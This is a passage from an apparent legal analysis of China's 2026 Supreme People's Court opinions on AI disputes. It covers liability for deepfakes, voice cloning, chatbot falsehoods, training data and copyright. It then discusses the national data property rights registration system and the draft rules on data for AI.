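The words "technically possible" could make the test stricter than the one in Liang's case, where the company only had to use standard industry techniques, because a company might match its rivals and still have ignored a well-known fix. But the list does not rank or weight its items, and Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, complains in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) that the standard for fault is still hard to apply. The complaint is fair, since a company can learn from article 3 what records to keep, but not how much safety is enough.

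The SPC also wants judges to distinguish general models from specialised ones, and open models from closed ones, because their makers have different degrees of control. Sun Haoliang (2026) writes in *规则转译* that medical and financial AI calls for a higher duty of care but not strict liability. A patient misled by a medical chatbot would therefore still have to prove that the provider was careless, although a smaller lapse would be enough.

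### Faces, voices and private lives

Article 4 has separate tests for faces and voices. A claimant who complains about a digital double must show that the defendant used AI to make a recognisable figure without consent, and used or published it. For a cloned voice, the claimant must show that the defendant used the claimant's voice as training material, imitated its timbre, intonation and pronunciation, and produced speech that identifies the claimant.

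The condition about training material could decide many voice cases. The artist who lost in Chengdu could not prove that the company had used the artist's recordings, because the company did not disclose its training data. Article 4 alone would not have helped the artist, but the evidence rules might have. As Sun explains, a judge may accept one side's claim as true if the other side controls the relevant electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand it over.

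The SPC did not specify who has to recognise the voice, so courts could still follow either the Beijing or the Chengdu court's answer. The Beijing court's test, which counts recognition by people in the relevant field, is more likely to be followed because the SPC chose that court's decision in Yin's case as a typical case.

Article 4 also covers defamation through digital figures that someone makes behave improperly or tell lies, whether this damages the person shown or somebody else. If the person shown is dead, close relatives can sue over an unauthorised figure that harms the dead person's name, likeness or reputation. This protection is weaker when the relatives themselves order a figure that the dead person would have hated. The SPC requires such figures to respect public order and good morals, but the relatives who paid for the figure would usually be the most likely to sue.

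Article 5 deals with doxxing, which Chinese internet users call "opening the box". Using AI to analyse someone's public phone number, accounts and posts infringes their privacy if the purpose is to pry and the analysis reveals private information. Each piece may have been public, but few people had the patience to combine them before AI could do it in minutes. The victim has to show that the purpose was prying, and a company running background checks will say it had a different purpose.

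Article 8 explains how courts should use injunctions in AI cases. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (Liu Yan, 2026) reports that Si Yanli, deputy head of the SPC's research office, gave the example at the press conference of someone whose face is in a fake sexual video. Damages a year later are of little use to that person. If the victim has evidence of the fake and of harm that would be hard to repair if the court waited, the court can order the person spreading the video to stop, and order the platform and the AI provider to act.

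The Civil Code already allowed such injunctions. Shen says the SPC has added a requirement that the measures suit the situation and go no further than necessary. An order to take down one video would easily meet that test, but an order that stops a generator from ever drawing a public figure probably would not, since it would also block cartoons and satire.

### Personal information in training data

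Article 6 contains the clearest permission for developers. They may generally train on personal information that people have made public themselves, or that someone else has lawfully made public, as long as they stay within a "reasonable scope" and the person has not expressly refused. If the use would significantly affect the person's rights, they need consent, as the law provides.

Judges decide what is reasonable by considering whether the model needs the information, how sensitive it is, how the use might affect the person, and what uses the person could have expected when publishing it. Sun traces the rule to Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which already let companies process public information within a reasonable scope. Judges had found "reasonable scope" hard to apply.

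They may still find it difficult. Hardly anyone who posted about a family holiday in 2015 expected the post to be used to train a chatbot. If judges take that seriously, developers will need consent to use a great deal of older material. If judges assume that everyone now knows about AI training, the permission will expand simply because developers keep relying on it.

The right to refuse is weak in practice because people rarely know which developers have collected their posts, and article 6 has no procedure for refusing. It also has no rule for refusals made after training, when deleting a post from the dataset does not remove what the model has learned from it.

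The permission covers only personal information. A blog post about looking after a sick parent, for example, contains personal information but is also a literary work, so a developer could satisfy article 6 and still face a copyright claim from the author.

### Notice to chatbot providers

In article 7, the SPC adapts the safe harbour for hosts of users' uploads to cover AI-generated content. If a chatbot's answers damage someone's reputation or privacy, that person can notify the provider. The provider becomes liable for the resulting harm if it does not promptly stop generating the content. The notice must contain preliminary evidence and the sender's real identity. Sun points out that it does not need a web address, because a false answer is not stored on a page before a user asks for it.

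Li, the claimant in Nanjing who was falsely said to have a criminal record, complained to the company before suing and so would have a good case under this rule.

Stopping a model from repeating something is harder than deleting a page, though. Tab's keyword filters did not keep Ultraman out of its pictures, and a chatbot can repeat a falsehood in endless new wordings. The provider could block a name altogether, but that would also suppress true answers about that person and everyone who shares the name. It may well do so anyway, because ignoring a notice can make it liable and it has little to lose by blocking too much. Businesses could exploit this to suppress accurate criticism.

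Despite the notice rule, a provider can be liable before it receives a complaint. Jiang Peishan reports that the adjudication committee was prepared to apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, the "red flag" rule. Under that article, a platform is jointly liable if the platform knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights through its service and did nothing. The drafters discuss this in their commentary but did not write a separate article on it.

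The red flag rule fits cases where a provider sees its users generating fake nudes of their classmates. It is poorly suited to hallucinations because it presupposes wrongdoing by the user, and someone who asks an innocent question has done nothing wrong. A victim of such a hallucination who has not sent a notice would have to prove ordinary fault under article 3. Users who maliciously steer a model into producing harmful content are liable themselves, and the provider is also liable if it fails to act after a notice.

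Article 7 would not have helped Liang. It protects reputation, privacy and similar personal rights, while Liang's complaint was about wasted time and money.

### Prices, products and cars

Customers can claim damages if a business uses an algorithm to give them unreasonably different prices or terms for the same product and this harms them. They can also claim punitive damages from sellers who commit fraud by using AI to impersonate a celebrity. Both rules appear in CCTV's report *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026). The second is easier to use because customers can see the fake celebrity on screen, but they seldom find out what other people paid, and a business can often describe a price difference as a discount for new customers.

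Physical AI products, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. Sun writes that judges should consider the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn on its own, and how much control the user has. Learning makes defects harder to identify, because a household robot may behave differently a year after it left the factory, and the manufacturer can blame the owner's habits. The line between products and services will also cause problems, because the same language model could give the same dangerous advice through a talking toy and through an app. On Sun's account, a child using the toy might benefit from strict liability, while a child using the app would have to prove fault.

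The SPC had already addressed driver-assistance systems in a guiding case released on 13 February, which Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) describes. In September 2025 a driver named Wang, who had been drinking, switched on a Level 2 system, which assists with steering and speed but needs human supervision. Wang bypassed the safety checks and went to sleep in the passenger seat, and the car eventually stopped and blocked a road. Although there was no accident, a court convicted Wang of dangerous driving and imposed a term of criminal detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. The SPC used the case to establish that drivers remain responsible while such a system is on.

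Under the Opinions, the manufacturer may also be responsible. If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver together cause an injury, the victim can sue the driver and the manufacturer or seller together under Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Shen explains that each pays according to its share of the responsibility, or equally if the court can't determine the shares. If the victim loses 1 million yuan and the court puts 70% of the responsibility on the driver, the manufacturer owes 300,000 yuan. Article 1172 does not require it to cover the driver's share, even if the driver can't pay.

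Buyers can also sue manufacturers and sellers who exaggerate what a car can do. The government banned vague terms such as "advanced smart driving" in August 2025, according to Caixin, but regulators' enforcement of that ban does not compensate misled customers. Article 20 covers the criminal liability of drivers who fit their own devices to fool the monitoring system and then cause an accident.

### An illustrator sues an image generator

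Article 12 covers AI output that infringes copyright. Nobody can escape liability by arguing that AI generated the content. Judges divide responsibility among the developer, the provider and the user according to the type of service, the source of the training data, what each contributed, what precautions they took and how much they earned.

Suppose an illustrator has spent ten years drawing a fox in a red raincoat. She finds that an image generator produces almost the same fox, and she sues the company that trained the model and runs the website.

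The illustrator has to show that she owns the copyright, which is simple if she drew the fox by hand. If she used AI, she may need the kind of records that Feng and Zhou lacked. Li Jian, the SPC's head of intellectual property, said at the press conference that she must then produce preliminary evidence that this generator made the picture and that it is substantially similar to her work (Meng Yaxu, 2026, *最高法发布重要《意见》*).

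According to Sun, when AI output serves as evidence, judges should consider how the prompt shaped the result and whether repeated tests agree. A single screenshot might therefore not be enough, and the illustrator should film the screen while running the same prompt many times. If "fox in a red raincoat" produces her fox in eight of ten runs, the model has very probably learned from her drawings. If she needed 200 words describing every button on the coat, the result reflects her prompt more than the model.

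An reports that if the company denies infringement, the court must order it to disclose where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. The company may also have to explain the science. Li Jian justifies this on the grounds that no outsider can get this evidence. If the records show that the company downloaded the illustrator's whole portfolio, it will have difficulty arguing that the resemblance is a coincidence. If the company refuses to produce the records without good reason, the judge may infer that the illustrator's claim is true.

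Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told An that this duty was the biggest breakthrough in the Opinions because it lets courts see inside the "black box". The duty would make a case like the Ultraman ones easier for the owner of a less famous character, because the Guangzhou court had presumed access largely from Ultraman's fame.

But the rule has gaps. The illustrator gets the records only after she has shown a similar picture, so an artist who just suspects that a company trained on her work can't use article 12 to find out. The duty also falls on developers, so if the illustrator sues a company like Tab, which rents someone else's model and has no training records, she might have to bring the model's developer into the case. And in a dataset of a billion pictures, a company may honestly fail to find a cropped picture of a fox with a different file name.

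A user who types the prompt also infringes if they knew or should have known of the earlier work, generated something substantially similar and had no excuse such as fair use. A fan who asks for the illustrator's fox by name would meet that test, but someone who asks for "a cute fox" and has never seen hers probably would not.

In a variation of this case, the records prove that the company trained on all 400 of her drawings, but the pictures it generates share only her brushwork and colours. Copyright does not protect style, so she has no claim over the output. She can object only to the training, and the SPC has given judges no rule on that, so she could prove the copying and still not know whether it was allowed. The four illustrators suing over Trik could end up in a similar position.

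The company also has reason to worry, because the records it discloses to defend against a claim over one picture could help every other artist in the dataset if the SPC later decides that training needs permission. Some developers may prefer to settle before a judge asks for the records.

### The two questions left open

The SPC gave no rule on whether AI output can have copyright, or on how to treat developers who train on other people's works without permission. Li Jian said this was because opinions differed greatly during drafting and both issues still needed to be better understood.

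According to Jiang Peishan, the drafters intend to guide lower courts through reference cases and answers on the Court Answers Platform until they have enough experience to make rules. The committee approved this plan. Liu Xinyuan (2026) notes in *以人为本智能向善*, an article for People's Court Daily, that higher courts can also take over cases that involve major interests or could establish a rule. The Trik suit looks like an obvious candidate for a higher court to take over.

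Sun praises the SPC for settling what it could and leaving the rest open, because a rushed rule might soon be out of date. Fang lists the same two unresolved questions first among the document's shortcomings. Foreign readers also noticed them. MLex put them in the headline of *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026), and Zhao warns companies that keeping good records of their training data will not resolve the underlying copyright question.

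The SPC has a better case for waiting to set rules on AI training than on AI output. A rule on training would affect nearly every developer and author in the country, and the Copyright Law may not allow courts to permit training. But Chinese courts have been ruling on AI output for years, and in April the SPC gave judges a test for it. The September Opinions did not withdraw that test, so it presumably still applies. However, a judge who reads both documents might well wonder whether the SPC has lost confidence in it.

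The argument for waiting is also weaker because the SPC chose a kind of document it can easily replace, so it could have offered provisional guidance and corrected it later. Lower courts would probably have treated that guidance as settled law. Still, waiting mostly hurts authors, because developers can go on training while an author who objects has to pay for a lawsuit to learn whether the training is legal.

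### Open source, patents and contracts

Article 13 protects people who give software away. Judges should consider the licence, its restrictions, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed, and grant "appropriate" relief from liability. A more definite rule applies to developers who offer modules of code free of charge and publicly explain the code's functions and security risks. If another person uses the code and infringes somebody's rights, the court may find the original developer not liable. The drafters explain, in commentary quoted by An, that these developers earn nothing from the licence and have little control over later users.

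The exemption makes sense for a volunteer who publishes a tool for resizing images. It is less clear how it applies to a company that releases a whole trained model. The model's parameters are not code in the ordinary sense, and the company may give them away to attract customers to its paid cloud service. Fang also finds the limits of the exemption unclear. Someone who shares a free Ultraman LoRA should not be able to rely on it, since the file's purpose is to copy Ultraman.

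The SPC addressed how much a human must contribute to a patentable invention, a question it avoided for copyright. Under article 14, a person who uses AI to make an invention is its inventor if they contributed creatively to its substantive features. An invention without a substantial human contribution cannot be patented. The invention must also use technical means that follow natural laws to solve a technical problem, and the application must explain it well enough for an ordinary specialist to carry it out.

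The difference is easier to understand given that patent law already defined inventors by their creative contribution, so the SPC only had to apply that definition to people who use AI. The definition will still be hard to apply. A chemist who asks a model for a new battery material, receives 500 candidates and tests them all has worked hard, but a judge could reasonably say that the creative contribution came from the model.

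Article 15 is about carrying out technology contracts. Liu Xinyuan mentions liability for breach among the problems that AI has made more pressing. For instance, a customer who orders a model that is "95% accurate" can easily end up in a dispute with the developer over whose test data should count.

### AI in litigation

Zhao writes that lawyers and litigants who use AI to write court documents or research cases must check that every law and case they cite is real, tell the court that they used AI, and take responsibility for the result. Checking citations matters more than disclosing AI use, because a false citation does the same damage whether or not the lawyer has admitted where it came from, and courts will soon learn nothing from the disclosure if nearly everyone uses AI.

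People who use AI to fabricate evidence or bring sham lawsuits face dismissal of their claims, fines, detention or prosecution. Courts must also be careful with evidence that merely looks technical. Chinese litigants often store files on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Sun explains that judges should check whether the platform is reliable and whether the data was genuine before it was stored. A blockchain can show that nobody has changed a screenshot since it was stored, but the screenshot may already have been fake.

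The adjudication committee strengthened the courts' own duties on evidence. Under article 17, judges must tell the parties what they need to prove and guide them in producing evidence. For technical questions, they must make proper use of lay assessors, appraisers, experts called by the parties, and technical investigators, who are specialists assisting the judge. This guidance should help claimants like the Chengdu voice artist, who may not know that they can ask for training records. But the process will be expensive in a dispute over a few thousand yuan.

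### Data under article 16

Article 16 sets norms for the use of data, a subject that Liu Guixiang had put at the centre of the May announcement. People's Court Daily lists the use of training data among the problems that led to the intellectual property articles, but explains only the rules on infringement, open source and patents. Sun briefly describes the protection for data as an extension of copyright, trade secret and unfair competition law to the AI industry.

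These are the same three routes the appeal court laid out in the Datatang case, so how well the law protects a dataset would still depend on how its holder made and shared it. The SPC could not have gone much further, because a policy document can't create a right. Article 16 gives a company no title to the data it holds that would be enforceable against everyone.

Developers will learn more about how they may acquire data from the existing rulings and, for personal information, from article 6. The cases that those rulings left open, such as stolen data bought in good faith, scraping that ignores robots files, and distillation, are no easier to decide now. Knowing that unfair competition law applies to all three doesn't help a judge much, because the judge still has to decide whether the developer behaved improperly.

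A company can also lawfully hold a dataset that it might not be allowed to use. If a company buys 100,000 novels, scans them and arranges them for training, it has a good claim against a competitor that steals the files. The novelists may also have a claim against the company, but nobody can assess it until the SPC or the legislature decides whether training needs permission. None of the three bodies of law has a formula for dividing what a buyer pays for a dataset among the platform that collected the data, the users who supplied it and the firm that cleaned it.

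## Data property rights: registration and the rules being drafted

The rulings on scraping and copied datasets protect data without making anyone its owner. Since December 2022, Chinese policymakers have also been building a system in which businesses can register and trade rights in data. Liu Guixiang's phrase "data property rights" comes from that system. The National Data Administration issued rules on registration in July 2026 and draft rules on data for AI in November. Neither document is a law, so courts still have to decide what protection the rights give when someone violates them.

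### The 2022 policy

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council set out the scheme in a policy known as the "Data Twenty Measures". The scheme has three rights, which Huang and colleagues translate as the right to hold data resources, the right to process and use data, and the right to commercialise data products. The drafters deliberately avoided ownership, and officials explained at the time that the policy plays down who owns data and stresses who may use it.

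For example, a record of a taxi ride involves a passenger, a driver, a booking platform and perhaps a mapping company. If one of them owned the record, the others might need permission to use information about their own journey or business. The policy also promises businesses a reasonable return on the labour and money they put into data, provided the data involves no personal information or public interests.

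A policy document can't give anyone a right to sue, and local legislatures did not create one either. Shenzhen's draft data regulation contained a "data right" that would have let its holder control data and profit from it, but the version that passed in 2021 protects only "property interests" in data products and services. Suzhou wrote the three rights into its own regulation in 2022. The law scholar Zhou Hanhua compared these local laws and concluded that none created a new right.

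### What the three rights cover

The National Data Administration's trial guidelines on registration, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026), define the rights more precisely. Huang and colleagues date them to April, but the agency posted the text on 4 July.

The right to hold lets someone keep data they obtained lawfully, or have another company keep it for them. The right to use lets them process, combine or analyse the data to improve their own business or produce new data. The right to supply, literally an "operating right", lets them provide the data to others, free or for payment. They can sell it, license it, invest it in a company or pledge it as security for a loan.

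The rights are independent, so a company may have all three or only one. Several companies may also have the same right in the same data, and none of them can use it to exclude the others. This is the biggest difference from ordinary property. For example, two companies can both hold valid certificates for the same temperature readings. The guidelines contain no rule on what either company can do about an outsider who has no right in the data.

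Businesses can generally register the rights to hold, use and supply data they collect lawfully in their own operations. Anyone who uses a program to scrape data from public websites can register the rights to hold and use it, but can register the right to supply it only for a product that does not substantially replace the source. They must also not have broken into a network, disrupted a service or defeated "effective technical measures".

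These conditions closely follow the platform cases. The word "effective" suggests that a scraper must have got past a real barrier. This matters to the dispute over robots files, which contain a request for programs to stay away but do not block them. A judge applying the 2025 data clause doesn't have to follow a registration rule, but a scraper could reasonably cite it.

### Who can register, and what the examiners check

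Registration is voluntary and open to individuals, companies and other organisations. Nobody can register data that Party and government bodies collect in their official work. Water, power and public transport companies can generally register the data they generate while serving the public.

Public institutions and companies can become registrars if their province recommends them and the National Data Administration selects them. A company needs at least 100 million yuan in paid-up capital. Every registrar needs two years' experience with data registration or trading, and full-time examiners who have worked in the field for at least three years. Shen Weixing, the Tsinghua professor, told Gao that the mix of institutions and companies combines public neutrality with market energy.

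It also creates a risk that applicants with doubtful data could seek out the registrar with the weakest checks, because registrars charge fees and may accept applications from anywhere in China. The guidelines try to prevent this through annual assessments. A registrar that wrongly registers data on purpose or through gross negligence can lose its place on the national list and may have to compensate anyone it harmed.

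The examiners must take reasonable care to check that the description is accurate, the source is lawful and the applicant's rights are clear. Their checks depend on how the applicant got the data. For purchased data, they read the contract, and for scraped data, they check that it was public and that the scraping was lawful. They may ask for more documents or contact other people with an interest in the data. They must refuse an application if the source is unlawful or if a dispute about who has the rights is unresolved.

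Registration should take ten working days, or 20 in complicated cases, not counting time for extra documents and objections. The registrar normally publishes a summary for five working days so that others can object. This gives people very little time to notice that someone else is registering data about them or taken from them, although they can still object after registration.

### What a certificate does

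A certificate normally lasts up to five years and can be renewed. The company holding it can use it to show a buyer what rights are for sale, or to show a bank or accountant that the company lawfully controls the data. Data exchanges and similar intermediaries must accept the certificate and may not repeat the checks without good reason. This is probably its main commercial value, since a seller could otherwise face the same questions from every exchange.

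In a dispute, the certificate is evidence of who has which right, much as Datatang's older certificate was. Parties who reject the registrar's view can go to court, or to arbitration if they have agreed to it, and the registrar must follow the result.

The certificate may be weaker evidence of what the registered data contained. Applicants submit a description and a sample, and can choose to add a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data does. A company that registers "loom readings, 2024–2025" without a fingerprint may have trouble proving two years later that a rival's file came from the registered set.

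### The older registers and their results

Datatang's certificate came from a separate system, the "data intellectual property" registers that the national intellectual property office began piloting in November 2022. The pilot now covers 17 provinces and municipalities. These registers are meant for processed data, while the National Data Administration's system also accepts raw data. Zhejiang province, for example, requires applicants to show that they collected the data lawfully, processed it with an algorithm, put intellectual effort into it and made something of practical use.

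The older system is much larger than the early trials under the National Data Administration. By the end of 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, the pilot regions had received more than 100,000 applications and issued over 48,000 certificates, which had supported more than 15 billion yuan in financing and licensing. Zhejiang accounts for most of this activity, with over 31,000 certificates by April 2026. In the National Data Administration trials, Xiamen had issued 83 certificates by February 2026, and the Hangzhou Data Exchange had issued a little over 300 by April.

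Huang and colleagues, whose research centre helped run the surveys, report answers from 1,049 registrants in Zhejiang in 2025. Only 171, or 16.3%, had put their registered data to any commercial use, and three-quarters of those had used it in their own products. About 26 had licensed it, 13 had transferred it, and 24 had combined the two. Even if these groups do not overlap, only about 6% of registrants had sold or licensed their data.

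Registrants in the survey reported average sales of 4.54 million yuan in 2024 from products and services connected with each registration, but more than half would have sold the registered data itself for less than 100,000 yuan. A few very large sellers may explain part of the gap. The rest probably reflects the value of the staff, software and customers behind the products, as Huang and colleagues caution. A bank that lends against a certificate should pay more attention to the price of the data itself.

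Huang and colleagues also say it is still unclear how the two systems relate. The new guidelines let registrars simplify the procedure for data that another register has already examined in the same way, but a company may still need to apply twice. If the two certificates name different companies, a judge will have to choose between them.

### A worked example

Suppose a textile mill uses sensors to record the vibration and temperature of its looms. It hires a data firm to clean a year of readings, and an AI developer trains a model on the cleaned data to predict breakdowns. The guidelines would assign the rights as follows.

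| Who, and which data | Hold | Use | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mill, its own readings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The data firm, readings it cleans for the mill | No, unless the contract says so | No, unless the contract says so | No, unless the contract says so |
| The data firm, "derived data" made from readings it had a right to use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The mill and the firm, data they pooled without a clear contract | Both | Both | Each needs the other's consent |
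| The developer, data it bought | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

The first dispute would probably be about "derived data", meaning data whose content, form or structure someone has substantially changed through expert processing, modelling or extraction, greatly increasing its value. Suppose the data firm sells the cleaned readings to the developer and says that it created a new dataset. If the firm was only working for a fee, it loses, because it never had a right to use the original readings. If the contract also let it use them for its own purposes, the outcome depends on what it did to them. Deleting duplicates and correcting clock errors is probably not enough. The firm has a better argument if it marked every reading that came before a breakdown, because it turned a log into training material.

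Pooled data could cause a second dispute. If the data firm adds repair records from its other customers and the contract doesn't cover the combined data, neither side can sell that data on its own. A developer that buys it from only one of them has bought from a seller with no right to supply it.

The machine's maker may also have a claim, since many makers collect readings from equipment after selling it. A mill that permits this can obtain the data and register all three rights, but the maker may be able to register them too if its contract allows. The maker could then sell the same readings to the mill's competitors. The mill's certificate would not stop those sales, so the mill needs a clause in the purchase contract that forbids them.

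Suppose the data firm had no right to sell and the mill sues. The mill has a contract claim against the firm but no contract with the developer. A registered right to supply gives the mill no separate claim against the developer, so it would have to show that the readings were a trade secret or that the developer used improper means under the data clause. That would be difficult if the data firm had deceived the developer. The developer could also argue that its model is itself derived data, since "modelling" is one of the listed methods. The guidelines do not settle whether a model's parameters count as data for this purpose.

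### Should data have an owner?

A clearer property right would help the mill. In *数据产权的法律表达*, Liu Wenjie (2023) argues that the right should initially belong to the data's producer, meaning whoever invests in making the data and decides how to make it. Liu sees no reason to treat data differently from other things people make and sell, since it is identifiable and valuable and takes work to produce. Under this approach, readings from a machine belong to the machine's owner or actual user, and the manufacturer needs permission to collect them.

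The main alternative is to let companies protect their data with passwords and contracts. Liu objects that thieves regularly get past technical barriers, and that companies left to defend themselves would spend more and more on security, with small ones losing out. Liu also argues that a company's failure to secure its data does not entitle others to take it. Unfair competition law is a poor basis for trade, in Liu's view, because judges weigh everyone's interests afresh in each case, while buyers need to know in advance what is for sale.

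Zhou Hanhua (2023) argues in *数据确权的误区* that new property rights in data would do more harm than good. He relies on a distinction Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants something must first get the owner's consent, at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it and later pay compensation set by someone else. Property rules work when people can easily bargain, as when they sell a house. Liability rules suit cases such as road accidents, where nobody can negotiate with every possible victim beforehand.

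Zhou puts data in the second group because many parties create, combine and reuse it almost continuously. A self-driving car can produce one to five terabytes of data an hour and still needs other people's data to drive safely. If every contributor had a right to refuse, any of them could block a useful project. Economists call the underuse of a resource with too many owners the "tragedy of the anticommons", the opposite of overgrazing on a common pasture. Zhou's example is patents that overlap so much that almost every one blocks the use of others.

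Zhou's best evidence comes from Europe. The European Commission considered a "data producer's right" in 2017 and dropped it after broad opposition, including from industry. Its 2022 proposal for a Data Act instead required companies that hold data from connected products to share it with users. Zhou also argues that China's data exchanges have struggled because they separate data from the business that gives it meaning, not because rights are unclear.

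Liu's proposal avoids part of this criticism because the right would be narrow, mainly protecting a producer's control over access to its own copy. Anyone could collect the same facts independently, and people could generally read and copy data on an open website, even with a crawler, if they did not break technical barriers. Two mills with identical readings could not block each other. But one model may need data from a thousand mills, and its developer would still have to negotiate with all of them unless it collected equivalent data itself. Liu answers that someone has to produce the data first, and companies that can't profit from sharing it will keep it to themselves.

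Zhou's argument also has a gap. Zhou says that data can have only liability-rule protection, but also that Chinese law already protects it more strongly, through consent rules and criminal penalties. A court that orders a scraper to stop is applying a property rule in Calabresi and Melamed's sense, because the scraper can't simply pay and continue. Courts can evidently give some data this protection without freezing the market, at least when the defendant is a competitor who broke in.

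The Zhejiang survey fits Zhou's view that paperwork alone doesn't produce much trade. It isn't a fair test of Liu's proposal, though, because the certificates there don't give their holders a property right. Liu also argues that a right has to exist before anyone can sensibly discuss how to record it, but the National Data Administration has started with registration.

Zhou and Liu also disagree about the three rights in the 2022 policy. Zhou sees them all as rights of use and thinks the debate about ownership can now end. Liu sees them as descriptions of one underlying property right at different stages of production, and rejects the "bundle" of independent rights that the guidelines nonetheless adopted. Liu asks how a company could reach the data if it transferred possession and kept only the right to use. Federated learning, which Liu also describes, weakens this objection. A developer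 trains its model on someone else's computers without receiving the data, so it has a valuable right to use without needing to hold the data.

The guidelines make the rights non-exclusive, which removes much of the danger Zhou describes but also much of what Liu wanted, because a buyer can't be sure that the seller is the only one entitled to sell the data. This is a sensible compromise for a trial, but investors may pay little for such a right.

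In *On the Relationship between Personal Information Rights and Data Property Rights*, Wang (2026) starts from the premise that interests in personal data such as privacy belong to the individual, and says the first task is to decide who has the property interest. The guidelines only require examiners to check that the applicant obtained the data in line with privacy law. A company with a certificate for customer records can therefore still lose a claim brought by a customer.

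### The November draft on data for AI

On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration released a draft of twelve measures, *关于完善数据规则 赋能人工智能创新发展的若干意见* (2026), that applies the three rights to AI. The public had until 6 December to comment. Under the draft, someone with a right to use data may use it for training and inference (running a finished model), and someone with a right to supply data may provide it to others for those purposes. Both must respect the law, their contracts and other people's lawful interests. This last condition leaves the copyright question open, because a developer with a right to use a dataset of novels could still infringe the novelists' copyright by training on it.

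Under the draft, if a contract doesn't specify what the data is for, the company that acquired it may train on it or supply it to others for training, subject to the law and other people's rights. This favours AI developers, because many older contracts don't mention AI. For example, a mill that shared its readings in 2019 to plan maintenance may not have expected them to be used to train a model that its competitors could buy. A judge might still find that the parties intended a narrower purpose, but sellers who want to forbid training should now put that in the contract.

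Businesses that use smart machines or cloud services would also have a right to obtain or copy their data, and the service provider would need their explicit authorisation to train on it. This would strengthen a mill's position against the maker of its smart looms. The provision covers only businesses, so it would not help a person whose watch records their heart rate.

The National Data Administration encourages AI companies to set up data departments and to obtain good data in exchange for money, other data or access to models. It also suggests that they give back to creators by offering them free, high-quality AI tools, though illustrators who have lost commissions to image generators are unlikely to see free access as adequate compensation. The draft would "explore" longer-term ways to share benefits, but it sets no rate and requires no one to pay.

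Under the measure on liability, AI companies must take reasonable and necessary steps to avoid generating content that is illegal or infringes privacy, trade secrets or copyright, and must handle complaints promptly. A company that has done so and followed the relevant rules can rely on this as a factual basis for reducing or avoiding liability. Companies may care more about this defence than about the prohibitions, which Yicai put in the headline of its report on the draft.

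The defence would add little where liability requires fault, because judges already consider precautions. It would not excuse a service that itself copies a protected character, as Tab did, because an administrative document can't change copyright law.

The most important proposal for developers covers data that turns out to have a bad source. A buyer's reliance on a registration certificate would be an important factor in deciding whether the buyer took reasonable care, whether it was at fault, and whether to reduce its civil or administrative liability. A certificate would give the developer in the mill example stronger evidence than the data firm's word.

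Developers may stop asking where data came from once they see a certificate. An examiner may have approved a dataset after ten working days even though the developer's own engineers could see it was stolen, for instance because it contained another company's internal codes. Courts should treat the certificate as a reason to trust the seller only when nothing else gave the developer cause for doubt. The wording allows this, since a certificate would be one factor among several.

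A developer that has trained a model could also keep its rights in the model if someone later finds a problem with the data, as long as it accepts its legal liability and breaks no law. This is in effect the liability rule that Zhou favours, because the developer pays for the wrong and keeps the model. The rule makes sense when a dataset of millions contains a few bad records, since destroying the model would cause a far greater loss than the data did. It is much harder to defend when a developer knowingly buys stolen data, because damages become a cost of training. The final version should distinguish between these cases, which the draft does not do.

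### What the State Council plans

Under the State Council's intellectual property plan for 2026–2030 (*知識財産権の保護及び活用に関する第 15 次 5 カ年計画*, 2026, translated by Japan's trade agency), the government will "improve" protection rules for algorithms and AI-generated content, but only "explore" rules for data as intellectual property. It also wants regions rich in data to continue their reforms, so the older registers are likely to survive alongside the new one. None of the plan's six numerical targets concerns AI or data.

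The State Council intends to revise the administrative regulations under the Copyright Law at an appropriate time, a less noticeable item that could matter more to AI developers. Article 24 of the law allows exceptions made by administrative regulation, so such a revision could permit AI training without an amendment by the legislature. The plan calls for a copyright system suited to AI but does not mention a training exception, and it could equally lead to a duty to pay authors.

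### What remains for the courts

Before officials fill the gaps in these documents, judges will have to decide when cleaned data becomes derived data, which of two conflicting certificates to believe, whether a careful buyer may keep using data that someone else stole, and what a registered holder can demand from a third party. Article 16 of the September Opinions leaves them with copyright, trade secret and unfair competition law, none of which refers to the three rights.

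The SPC has said that more guidance is coming. In March 2026, *China fast-tracks AI judicial rules to clarify copyright, data boundaries* (MLex, 2026) reported that the court was drafting judicial rules and policy guidance on AI and data-related rights. Six days later, *China reaffirms push for data-rights framework amid rising disputes* (Li, 2026) cited a senior judge as saying that the court was pressing ahead with guidelines on protecting data rights. Neither report makes clear whether the planned guidance will include a judicial interpretation on data, and the SPC does not appear to have published a draft of one.

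The SPC can use an interpretation only to explain how to apply existing law. It could tell judges how much weight to give a certificate, or when buying data that someone else obtained improperly counts as improper means under the data clause. Only a new law could turn the three rights into property that a company can enforce against everyone.
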